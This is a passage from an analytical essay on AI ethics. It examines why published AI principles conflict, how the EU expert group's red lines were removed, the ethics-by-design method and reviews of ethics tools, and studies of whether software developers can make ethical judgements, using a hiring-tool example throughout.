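A second explanation is that the groups writing the principles wanted different things. Companies want freedom to build products, governments want investment and public confidence, and campaigners want limits on companies and governments. If these aims shaped the documents, each type of group should have written different principles, and companies should prefer promises that commit them to little.

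Companies and governments each issued 24% of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, while civil society organisations issued 17%, other non-profit organisations 16% and academic institutions 12.5%. The mix varied by region. Companies wrote 35% of the North American documents, while academic institutions wrote five of the 11 from China. Readers often cannot tell which individuals were responsible, because 132 of the documents name no authors.

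The contents do vary by issuer, as the explanation predicts. Companies most often asked for reliability, which their customers also pay for. But institutions of the same type do not always share interests. Corrêa and colleagues repeat an example from an earlier survey, in which a Chinese white paper of 2018 accepted that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to, whereas an Indian government discussion paper wanted the public to know enough to give effective consent. The leading concern also changed over time, from accountability in 2017 to transparency in 2018. Corrêa and colleagues tentatively suggest that scandals such as COMPAS and Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising drove such shifts.

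Company interests cannot fully explain why so few of the documents proposed binding rules. Across the collection, only 4.5% did, while 98% offered non-binding guidance (a few did both). Governments can make law, yet only 18.7% of their documents proposed any.

Critics often make the harsher charge of ethics washing, in which people use ethical statements or procedures to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing their conduct. Ben Wagner made this charge in the title of his 2018 essay, "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation". *Ethics as attention to context* explains that principles attract companies because they leave room for manoeuvre, while laws can set hard limits on innovation.

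A common example is the advisory council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) note in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that the members were unpaid, were to meet four times a year, and could only give advice that Google's developers were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, following criticism of its membership.

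Since outsiders can rarely establish a company's intentions, Biddle and his co-authors propose judging its behaviour instead. They ask whether its ethics office has power inside the organisation. To have power, the office must help other units cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and do work that is central to theirs. The ethics office at the hiring company would have real power if its staff could hold back the tool until someone justified the gap in false positive rates, but it would be symbolic if they could only send memos that the engineers could ignore.

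Ethics washing, however, is a poor explanation of inconsistency. As Biddle and his co-authors define it, it depends on a gap between what an organisation professes and what it does, so a company whose principles are consistent could still be guilty of it. The connection is indirect, because people who do not intend to act on their principles have little reason to find out whether those principles conflict.

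Voluntary principles also have defenders. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, argues that law and ethics are both necessary and that neither is enough. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she points out that many binding European laws already applied to AI, and that in June 2019 the expert group asked lawmakers to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 of an opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss moral philosophy along with the companies that misuse it. The European Union's voluntary guidelines did not prevent regulation, since it adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, but they may have delayed it.

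### The red lines in the European guidelines

Most organisations did not publish their drafting disputes, but several people involved in the European guidelines have described theirs. The Commission appointed 52 experts in June 2018 and gave them nine months. One was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and ten from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers.

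*No red lines*, an article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, gives Metzinger's account. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document, and the final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE had made sure of this. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists.

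The successive drafts support part of this story. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a law firm's summary, reports that a leaked early version listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The draft published in December 2018 called similar applications "critical concerns" and said the experts disagreed about how much concern these applications raised. The wording did soften, but the drafts do not show who demanded the change, and Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side.

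Other members saw the outcome differently. In a statement for DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the guidelines a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced them. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, supported the guidelines' values and objectives in *Laying down the law on AI* but insisted that they could only be a first step. Even Metzinger, in extracts reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, called the guidelines the best text in the world on the subject, though he also called them "deliberately vague" and a compromise he was not proud of.

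Smuha gives the fullest reply. The group's rules called for consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. She also says that the most controversial points often did not divide industry from everyone else. One such point was whether to mention the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task humans can. The experts argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if a section on long-term risks stayed in. The group reduced it to a footnote saying that some members took such risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic.

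Smuha's reply is convincing on long-term risks but weaker on the red lines. Under a consensus rule, a faction can block a sentence more easily than it can insert one, which favours whoever wants the text to say less. A document negotiated this way is likely to be vague wherever its drafters disagreed, and the European guidelines largely are. They do tell developers not to proceed with a system in its current form if no acceptable trade-off exists, but they do not list the systems to which this applies.

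Removing the red lines probably reduced the number of conflicts. An absolute ban on facial recognition would conflict with the prevention of harm whenever the police could use the technology to find a kidnapped child. Once the ban became a concern to weigh, developers could respect both principles on paper, but they had less guidance on what to do. The AI Act later restored some of the red lines in narrower form by banning certain kinds of social scoring and restricting live facial recognition by the police.

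### A foundation in human dignity

Some philosophers think the inconsistency began before anyone drafted principles. Hanna and Kazim's *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics* (2021) describes the field as a "big tent" that covers legal compliance, futurism and even moral panic without any shared basic concepts. (Kazim also co-wrote the three-phase account.) On this view, people who start from unrelated ideas should produce inconsistent principles, and a single foundation should help.

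Hanna and Kazim propose a foundation taken from Immanuel Kant, who held that persons have dignity and are irreplaceable, unlike things with a price, which can be replaced by something of equal value. In their view, respecting a person's dignity requires never treating the person merely as a means or a thing, treating them only in ways they can rationally consent to, and treating them kindly, which means attending to their true needs. From this they derive a ranked set of moral principles, some absolute and others holding only when all else is equal.

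They defend dignity by asking a sceptic whether he could rationally consent to being beheaded merely because of his skin colour. He will say no, and they argue that any adequate reason he gives will amount to an appeal to his own dignity. But he could answer that he wants to go on living, and many moral theories can explain why his death would be bad without appealing to dignity.

If people accepted the theory, it would settle some disputes. Hanna and Kazim hold that only persons can be morally responsible and that machines cannot be persons, because consciousness requires a living body. This would resolve the strict contradiction over whether an AI system can itself be accountable, but only by siding with those who say it cannot. The argument depends on a contested theory of mind, which anyone who thinks a computer could be conscious has reason to reject.

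Other conflicts would reappear inside the theory. In the hiring example, some applicants decline to state their ethnicity, and the company considers inferring it to test for bias. Hanna and Kazim forbid anyone to enter a person's private sphere without explicit or implicit rational consent. Implicit consent means that the person would agree from behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's device for reasoning without knowing who one is. Someone who might turn out to belong to group B could agree, because the test protects her from discrimination. She could also refuse, because she might turn out to be someone a leaked record would endanger. The company now has to decide which answer is rational, rather than weigh privacy against fairness, but the same two considerations still support opposite answers.

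The same happens with speech. Hanna and Kazim consider oppression morally wrong but mere offence morally insignificant, so a social media company would have to decide whether a hostile post is oppressive or merely offensive, which its users were already arguing about.

The theory also has trouble comparing numbers of lives. Hanna and Kazim compare a person's dignity to a transfinite number, an infinite quantity larger than any price, and infer that saving two people is twice as good as saving one. But doubling an infinite cardinal number *κ* leaves it unchanged (2 × *κ* = *κ*), so two lives would be worth exactly as much as one. Two lives may well matter more than one, but that conclusion needs a separate rule for counting people, which dignity does not supply.

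The European guidelines offer a partial test, because the experts chose fundamental rights as a common foundation. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* derived autonomy from human dignity and informed consent from autonomy, but offered "no set way" to resolve conflicts between the principles. Hanna and Kazim could answer that such documents invoke dignity without explaining it. Even so, people who agreed on the foundation later disagreed about facial recognition and weapons.

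### One list for every system

The simplest explanation is that many authors wanted one list to cover every use of AI. Only 55.5% of the documents surveyed by Corrêa and colleagues defined AI. Mittelstadt argues that the range of people and interests involved pushes any search for common values towards abstraction.

A principle of transparency or redress that covers both credit scoring and weapons has to leave out most of what would guide either. A bank can be transparent by telling a rejected borrower which facts counted against her, and it can still grant the loan if it made a mistake. An army cannot explain an automated strike to its target in advance, and no appeal will bring back a civilian it killed by mistake.

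The European experts recognised this. They planned use cases on medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving cars, insurance premiums, and police profiling. They also wanted to test their checklist on a few such cases before releasing it, but according to Smuha the deadline made that impossible. They persuaded the Commission to run a pilot afterwards, because they did not think a single method would suit every context.

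Breadth was probably not the main cause of the inconsistency. In December 2018 a commission of the Council of Europe, an international human rights organisation, adopted a charter that covered only AI in courts, yet Smuha notes that its principles largely overlap with those of the European guidelines. A narrower scope makes it possible to write more specific principles but doesn't guarantee them. Some conflicts also remain however narrow the scope is, as when the two measures of fairness conflict within a single round of recruitment for one job.

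### Which explanation fits which fault

Ambiguity has the clearest causes, which are the breadth of the principles and the negotiation behind them. We cannot tell from the European case which mattered more, because the drafters were covering every kind of AI while bargaining with one another. Self-interest helps explain why the ambiguity lasted, since a company that can choose its own definition of fairness has little to gain from a stricter one.

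Strict contradictions arose mostly because different organisations wrote their principles separately and nobody had to reconcile them. The principles also lack a common foundation because the organisations belonged to different kinds of institutions and traditions. This explains the problem better than Hanna and Kazim's claim that the field lacked foundations, which largely restates it.

Two things probably explain why the documents have no rule for which principle takes priority. Negotiators avoid ranking principles because a ranking would make it clear that some of the negotiators had lost. And once the documents were published, AI development had few bodies like medicine's ethics committees and licensing boards to settle hard cases. Mittelstadt's argument is strongest on this second point.

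None of the five explains most of the ordinary conflicts between principles. A broad list contains more conflicts because it covers more situations in which two principles can disagree. But even a single honest author, writing only about recruitment and starting from one moral theory, would still face the conflict between protecting privacy and preventing bias.

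## Ethics by design and what it asks of developers

When a list of principles leaves a conflict unresolved, the people who build a system usually have to deal with it. Supporters of ethics by design want to prepare them for this by assigning ethical tasks to each stage of development, so that a team looks for bias or privacy risks while it can still change the design. The AI4People Institute's definition of ethics by design also includes monitoring the AI system.

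Ethics by design assumes that some design choices do good or harm almost regardless of how people use the product. An app that collects its users' personal data and shares that data without consent violates their privacy whatever they use the app for. Other harms depend on who uses a system and why, so careful design can make them less likely but cannot rule them out.

### Related approaches

Privacy by design covers only one value. Its seven principles, which Morley, Floridi and colleagues list in *From What to How* (2019), include making privacy the default setting and protecting data for as long as a system holds it. In the hiring example, these principles would limit how long the company keeps applications, but they would not show whether the tool overlooks suitable people from group B.

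A team using ethics by design normally starts from a fixed list of principles. In value sensitive design, which the American researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, designers instead look for the values of the people a system affects and build from those. They might learn that applicants care most about getting a quick answer, which is on none of the usual lists. Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, compare this approach with two others and conclude that value sensitive design needs a stronger link to law and politics. They also discuss embedded ethics, in which an ethicist joins the development team. The ethicist can spot problems that no list anticipated, but the results depend heavily on their judgement, and a company can ignore the advice.

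Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that reason morally. Their version of the hiring tool would represent a duty to be fair and weigh it against the employer's wishes before each recommendation. In ethics by design, the team does the moral reasoning, and the finished tool may do nothing except rank people. The tool closest to machine ethics in Morley and colleagues' collection is a method for checking that an autonomous system never deliberately chooses an action it has classed as unsafe.

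Morley and colleagues use "ethics by design" more narrowly and critically, for designs that take options away from people. Their example is a speed bump, which slows ambulances along with everyone else. They prefer "pro-ethical design", which they compare to a speed camera that still lets a driver speed in an emergency and pay the fine. A hiring tool that hid all the applicants it did not recommend would work like the speed bump, but it would work more like the camera if recruiters could interview those applicants by giving a reason.

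### From six values to 63 tasks

Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow developed one of the most detailed versions of ethics by design in two EU-funded research projects. They then wrote the European Commission's 2021 guidance, which builds on that version. The guidance carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU policy, and researchers applying for EU funding do not have to follow it.

Ethics by design starts with six values: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. Developers turn each value into ethical requirements, which are conditions the system must meet, and then turn the requirements into tasks for particular stages of development. Finally, they fit the tasks into their existing working method and pick tools to carry them out, such as a datasheet that describes a dataset's origin and limits.

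Transparency, for example, requires among other things that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The hiring company would add this requirement to the tool's specification. Its designers would plan a notice for applicants and check that nothing in the interface could pass for a human recruiter, and its programmers would build the notice. In testing, the team would ask applicants whether they had understood that software was assessing them. If they had not, the tool would fail the test despite the notice.

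Brey and Dainow want developers to treat a failure to meet an ethical requirement as they would treat a bug. They consider a system unfinished if it does its job but fails such a requirement. They prefer ready-made tasks to open discussion because they think engineers generally lack training in ethical analysis.

The guidance contains 63 numbered tasks in six stages. The stages need not run in strict order, since many teams work in repeated cycles.

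| Stage (number of tasks) | A sample task | The task in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives (2) | Consult the people whom the system will affect | Ask applicants and recruiters what could go wrong if software recommends people for interview |
| Specification of requirements (5) | Check whether the planned techniques suit the ethical requirements | Avoid a model whose recommendations nobody could explain to a rejected applicant |
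| High-level design (21) | Design a record of how the team selects, acquires, stores and uses data | Plan a log of the past hiring records that the tool learns from |
| Data collection and preparation (6) | Assess the data for bias before relying on them | Check whether managers used to underrate people from group B |
| Detailed design and development (21) | Check the algorithm for bias | Change an applicant's group, leave everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changes |
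| Testing and evaluation (8) | Test the system against its ethical requirements and repair any failures | Compare the tool's error rates in groups A and B |

Brey and Dainow say that a team should not proceed past the first stage if a system's purpose is fundamentally incompatible with the values. In later stages, the requirements depend on what is at stake. A system that approves personal loans must be able to explain every decision, while one that manages appointments can be less transparent. The hiring tool is closer to the loan system.

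A common complaint is that the method takes too much work. Brey and Dainow reply that even half of one percent of a project's time could amount to weeks or months, and that a team has to learn the method only once. Their estimate looks high, since half of one percent of a project of four person-years is about one working week, or 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. Teams may skip tasks that do not apply to them, but a proper consultation with job applicants would take the whole week.

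### Clear instructions and open ones

Some of the tasks are specific. Developers must record where their datasets came from and name the people responsible for each ethical requirement. They should also check that error logs do not expose personal data, which can happen when a program crashes while reading someone's file. An outsider could easily check whether the company had done these things. Comparing error rates by group is an equally clear task, although the guidance calls only for tests on "specific populations" and leaves the choice of test to the team.

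The European Commission's guidance also partly addresses whether the company should guess the ethnicity of applicants who decline to state it. Under the guidance, the company should not create new personal data unless it has to. It must protect the guesses as carefully as the facts people supplied, and the guesses must not mislead anyone or significantly affect an applicant's rights. Brey and Dainow add that data minimisation (collecting no more than necessary) "should never be leveraged to hide bias". The company therefore can't use privacy to excuse not checking for bias. But the same sentence requires it to deal with bias without harming privacy rights, so it still has to judge how much checking is necessary.

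The instructions cover less of the team's work on fairness. In the larger round of recruitment, the team can calculate, without making any ethical decision, that the tool recommended 20% of the unsuitable applicants in group A but only 5% of those in group B. The team then has to decide for itself whether the gap is a bug.

The guidance defines fairness as equal rights and opportunities and says that this does not require identical outcomes. The company can therefore argue that its unequal recommendation rates, 50% and 20%, are not unfair in themselves. But the definition does not help it choose between equally reliable recommendations and equal false positive rates. The guidance also rules out patterns of discrimination that "unduly burden" a group, but the developer has to decide which burdens are undue.

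Brey and Dainow left this open on purpose. They expect each organisation to work out what a value means for its own product, because no single document could do so for every kind of AI. This is reasonable because a measure of fairness that suits bail decisions may not suit hiring. However, the published guidance still contains what look like a reviewer's comments, and one asks for recommendations tailored to different types of data.

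The guidance ends with a checklist for the first stage. Developers answer yes or no to each statement and, where they answer no, explain how they will reduce the risk. Companies that had planned for different measures of fairness could all answer yes to the statement that the system "is designed to avoid algorithmic bias".

### What reviewers found in the tools

Brey and Dainow rely on existing tools for many of their tasks, so their method works only as well as those tools do. In 2019, Morley and colleagues searched three academic databases and Google for material that could help machine-learning developers, and reviewed 425 sources. They sorted the tools they found into a grid with a row for each of five principles and a column for each of seven stages. For example, they put a procedure for auditing privacy in the box for non-maleficence at the monitoring stage.

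The tools were spread very unevenly over the 35 boxes. Developers had the most tools to choose from for explaining a system's results during testing. Almost all the tools for beneficence belonged to the early planning stages, and the column for deployment was nearly empty. Few tools helped anyone assess a system's effects on individuals, and even fewer helped them assess its effects on society.

Morley and colleagues suggest that explanation attracted so much work because it looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. They doubt that the resulting tools give people meaningful explanations. One popular kind of tool shows what would have changed the result. For example, a lender that refused a woman a mortgage because of her sex could truthfully tell her that she would have got it with a much higher income, without mentioning the real reason.

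Most of the tools were hard to use because they came with little advice on how to apply them. Even those with free code often had thin documentation and required a lot of skill. Morley and colleagues based these findings on published material and did not watch developers at work. They also left out tools made for a single industry and could not see those that companies keep private, so some developers were probably better equipped than the grid suggests.

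Ayling and Chapman asked in *Putting AI ethics to work* whether AI ethics tools were fit for purpose, judging them against long-established practice in fields such as environmental protection and finance. They collected 169 documents on AI ethics and kept the 39 that offered a practical tool. They classed 16 of these as impact assessments, 16 as audits and seven as technical or design tools.

All 16 impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire. Five included a way for affected people to take part, and only one included a baseline study, which records conditions before a project begins. Without a baseline, the hiring company could show how many people from group B its tool recommends, but not whether recruiters interviewed more of them before they had the tool. Developers and quality staff applied most of the tools and managers read the results, while users and the wider public rarely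 had a role. Only five of the tools involved anyone outside the organisation.

Ayling and Chapman conclude that the tools can supply evidence for a decision, but without strong oversight may encourage a checklist mentality and "performative gestures" that amount to ethics washing. Their classification involved some judgement, because the documents used "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely and only a small team did the coding. The finding that insiders mostly assess themselves does not depend much on how the two terms are distinguished.

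Later reviews were also critical. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found a mismatch between the work they called for and the support they gave. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most of the toolkits described fairness as both social and technical, yet concentrated on technical work with models. They gave people in non-technical roles vague tasks such as "raising concerns". *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* concludes that most toolkits oversimplify ethics too much to bring about much change. It draws partly on earlier reviews, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement from a new sample would be.

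Research on AI in hospitals gives some evidence of what developers do with ethical principles. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 673 such papers, published up to the end of 2023, and compared them with six principles from the World Health Organization (WHO). Of these papers, 49% discussed inclusiveness and equity in depth, 45% transparency, 29% responsibility and 6% sustainability. The average paper covered two principles in depth, both before and after the WHO published its guidance in 2021.

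Only 44 of the papers described the development of a particular AI application. Of these, 35 discussed at least one principle in depth, but Ihaddouchen and colleagues found that the developers rarely put the principles into practice. One team that did so built a model to predict deaths in intensive care and added a display of how much each factor mattered over time. Another team only mentioned that explanations were relevant. None of the 44 applications had reached routine use, and only one had been tested in real time.

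These figures describe what researchers wrote, and a team may have done ethical work that it left out of its paper. The figures probably also overstate how much attention hospital AI researchers give to ethics, because the review included only papers that discussed at least one of the principles. Ihaddouchen and colleagues recommend ethics by design as a remedy, but did not compare teams that used it with teams that did not.

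### Dividing the work with an outside board

Two years after their review, Morley and Floridi wrote *Ethics as a service* with four co-authors. They had come to see most tools as either too flexible or too strict. A company that writes its own principles, picks its own tools and checks its own work can choose whatever suits it. If an outside body dictates all of this, the rules will often fit the product badly, and the developers may stop thinking for themselves.

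One proposal would divide the work of AI ethics between an independent board and a company's developers. It is modelled on cloud computing, where customers can build their own software on a platform that someone else runs. The board, with members from several disciplines, would write the ethical code together with the people whom the company's products affect. It would also approve a list of tools, set the procedure for applying them, and regularly audit the whole company. The developers would decide what each principle means for their product and choose tools from the list. They would also review their work at three points, asking whether they are building the right system, whether they are building it the right way, and whether it still works properly after release. They would have to publish their decisions and their reasons.

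In the hiring example, the board would require fairness and the developers would still choose how to measure it. But they would have to state publicly why they had accepted a gap in false positive rates, and the board could question their reasons at the next audit. The board's members would not be company employees, but they would have access to the company's data and code, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

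It is unknown whether this works. The proposal was untested when it appeared, apart from a partial pilot at Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports technology start-ups. The people reporting on the pilot were close to it, since three of the six had worked at Digital Catapult and Floridi chaired its ethics board. They acknowledged that the audits would cost money and suggested matching oversight to the risk.

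### A completed process and an unanswered question

The main criticism of ethics by design is that a team can complete the whole process without answering the ethical question. The hiring company could record its data sources, calculate every error rate, fill in the checklist and file the results, and still never decide whether the gap between 20% and 5% is acceptable. It would then be accepting whatever the tool's existing settings produce. *Ethics as a service* also warns that developers may treat an ethics tool as a one-off test. By the time the system goes live, the ethical considerations in the business case may no longer be reflected in the code, and the completed paperwork gives people a false sense of security.

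Bleher and Braun argue that part of the problem is theoretical, because approaches that start from principles and apply them with tools lack a justified way of handling trade-offs. On this view, adding more tasks would not help, because a developer facing a conflict between values needs a reason to prefer one over another.

In 2020, after piloting its first checklist, the European Commission's expert group published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Organisations use it voluntarily to check their systems against the seven requirements in the group's guidelines, and it is one of the 39 tools that Ayling and Chapman reviewed. Its questions on fairness cover whether the organisation considered other definitions before choosing its own, whether it consulted the communities affected, and whether it measures fairness by the definition it chose. These questions make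 the choice harder to overlook, but the hiring company could answer yes to all three whichever measure it had picked, and it does not have to show anyone its answers.

Brey and Dainow defend design processes by distinguishing routine issues, which developers can handle by completing set tasks, from special ones, which need reflection, preferably with an ethicist who assesses the project at an early stage. But routine issues can also raise hard questions. Brey and Dainow class algorithmic bias as routine, and measuring it may be, but choosing between two measures of fairness that cannot both be satisfied is not. The European Commission's guidance also suggests bringing in an ethicist only "if available".

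Morley, Floridi and their co-authors give the stronger reply. They want a process to make developers notice a trade-off, decide, and explain the decision in public, so that developers can defend even an imperfect choice. They do not expect the process to produce the right answer. They compare principles to a constitution, which nobody criticises for failing to regulate medical appliances directly. On this view, a company that never decides has not completed the process, because it has not given the required explanation.

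That answers the criticism only where the process requires such an explanation and someone reads it. A form could easily include questions about which measure of fairness the team chose, which ones it rejected and why, but the team could complete it by writing "We chose equal reliability because our customers prefer it." Under ethics as a service, the outside board could reject that reason, whereas a company that assesses itself with ALTAI would have to reject its own answer.

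## Whether engineers should judge ethical questions

At the hiring company, a few developers decided that the tool's recommendations should be equally reliable for both groups. The decision affects 2,000 applicants, none of whom had a say in it. Even if the developers had published excellent reasons, people could still ask whether the decision should have been theirs. The case against leaving such decisions to engineers runs as follows:

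1. Choices about a system's design settle ethical questions.
2. Under ethics by design, developers make those choices.
3. Judging ethical questions well takes competence, authority and independence.
4. Developers often lack at least one of these.
5. So somebody else should do the judging.

Competence is the ability to notice an ethical question, find the relevant facts and reasons, and weigh them sensibly. Authority is the power to have a decision carried out and an accepted right to make it for the people it affects. Independence means having no strong personal stake in the answer and being able to give an unwelcome one without losing one's job.

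In the hiring example, a competent developer would see that the gap in false positive rates may be unfair and would know which errors hurt applicants most. A developer with authority could hold back the tool until the company had justified the gap. An independent developer could conclude that the company should not sell the tool at all.

### Who makes the decisions

An everyday example of a design choice with ethical content comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) quotes an interviewee who worked on predicting patients' risks. The team had sometimes chosen a model that was easier to explain over a slightly more accurate one, and so had decided how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

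Design does not settle every ethical question, but it often determines which ones users will face. The same interviewee described a procedure that let clinicians send patients for further review even if the software had not flagged them, but somebody had to design that procedure. A practitioner in another study seemed to leave ethical questions to users, comparing developers to people who make guns for an army: "you just did your job and you made the tool." But users cannot always correct what a system does. A recruiter who sees only the recommended applicants, for example, cannot consider the others.

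The claim that developers make the choices is more doubtful. In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people who build AI systems in Australia, a third each from universities, the public sector and private companies. One of them made the comparison with guns. The interviewees placed much of the responsibility on lawmakers, employers and clients, who set the terms of the work, and on users and the machines, which behave in ways nobody planned. One said that an organisation using data first asks whether something is legal, and that asking whether it is ethical is "nice to think about". Another praised their employer as highly ethical but could not remember what the letters in its motto stood for.

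Suppliers make some of the choices too. Widder and Nafus point out in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* that engineers build AI systems from existing software modules that many people have worked on. The hiring company's developers might build their tool on another firm's language model without knowing much about its training data.

This objection exposes a tension in the argument, which seems to assume both that developers make ethical choices and that they lack the power to make them. If clients and managers make those choices instead, it hardly matters whether developers have the authority to make them well.

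Both claims can be true, but of different decisions. One interviewee told Orr and Davis that someone is always telling developers "what to do, not how to do it". Another would spend no more than an afternoon improving a model. Developers have what Orr and Davis call an "autonomy of necessity", because they cannot seek approval for technical decisions that nobody else fully understands. So they settle many small questions by default, because no one is watching, and lose control of the large ones that cost money. At the hiring company, they may decide without asking anybody what score an applicant needs for an interview, yet be unable to delay the launch by a week.

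The three requirements may also be too strict. Judges have authority and independence but often know little about software, and doctors make ethical decisions every day while working for hospitals with budgets to meet. Nobody could judge if they first had to meet all three requirements fully. A more reasonable version would treat the requirements as matters of degree, demand more of each as the possible harm grows, and let several people meet them together. But that version supports sharing the judgement and no longer shows that engineers should give it up.

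### What developers notice and how they choose

Professional bodies have long hoped that codes of ethics would improve developers' judgement. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, says its code should "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

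Each participant imagined having just joined a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 situations and, for each, chose one of two actions or "unsure". Seven situations came from questions on a programmers' forum, and four from an earlier experiment on business students.

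McNamara and his co-authors found that seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

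The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and it offered two courses of action where real developers usually have more. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. With about 50 professionals in each group, it was probably too small to detect a change of ten percentage points. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which codes reduced unethical choices, and two in which they had no significant effect. Their result gives good reason to doubt that giving developers a code changes much, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

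It is also weak evidence about whether the participants were competent to begin with. People who ignore a code of ethics may already know what it requires. Nearly all the professionals (100 of 105) thought ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation, yet 42 of them would have written the cheating software.

A side result suggests that developers might learn more from real cases than from codes of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the experiment had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see how their own decisions resemble notorious ones. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more scrupulous anyway.

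The CSIRO interviews show which ethical questions developers think of first. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues gave 21 scientists and engineers a summary of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles and asked them to discuss the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency in 18, privacy in 17 and fairness in ten. Human-centred values, which include people's rights and autonomy, came up in only three. This may be because engineers neglect what they find hard to measure, but several of these interviewees worked on land and water, where predictions about things like grass growth seldom treat anyone unfairly.

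The interviewees also had trouble when principles conflicted. The later paper on the same interviews reports that they often favoured one principle outright, whereas the researchers would have preferred a group of affected people to weigh the value and the risk together. One interviewee said they had deliberately worked on data with no privacy concerns because other data were so difficult to handle. Some did know when to ask for help, including one team that consulted a privacy officer about personal data and then had to alert its client to the problem. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that specialists may need to analyse and check ethical requirements alongside the engineers.

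Other developers have noticed serious problems without any list of principles. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were going to work on. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). One interviewee saw that rounding down the GPS coordinates of houses would wrongly deny some owners insurance, a problem that an outside ethicist reading a description of the product would probably have missed.

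Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns to report, so their survey cannot show how often engineers overlook a problem. It still counts against the idea that engineers as a group are morally unobservant. There is stronger evidence that engineers are bad at weighing principles than that they fail to notice problems. Developers can often see that something is wrong, but they have little practice in choosing between two principles, and a code of ethics does not seem to give them that practice.

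### What developers can change

The engineer who noticed the rounding problem also had a solution. The software could return a third answer, besides yes and no, for houses near a boundary, so that someone would check them. The client said she did not care, and when his manager threatened to fire him if he did not do the work, he quit.

Another developer had to add location tracking to an app that most employees had on their own phones, and proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work. In both cases the engineer was competent to find the problem and design a remedy, but someone else decided that the remedy was not worth implementing.

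Some engineers did get their way. One found an error in software for simulating construction cranes, and the company investigated at once because a series of crane accidents had made everyone nervous. Another, who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, told a manager to write him up or fire him, and the managers reconsidered. A researcher worried about software that identifies faces argued that his team was short of staff, and so steered the project towards the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person.

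Widder and colleagues found that the outcome of raising a concern depended heavily on how much of the business the concern called into question. Companies often want to fix bugs anyway, but an engineer who objects to a whole product has a harder task. One who worked for a payday lender thought it pointless to raise his concern, since he would have been asking the founders to close the company. Resignation sometimes led a client to cancel a project, but sometimes the company just hired a replacement.

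The people in this study averaged 17 years of coding experience, so they may have had more influence than most developers. But they were volunteers describing their own conduct, and their managers might have told these stories differently. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of the 421 developers in a broader 2024 survey had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. That regret is equally consistent with developers lacking power and with nobody having foreseen the harms.

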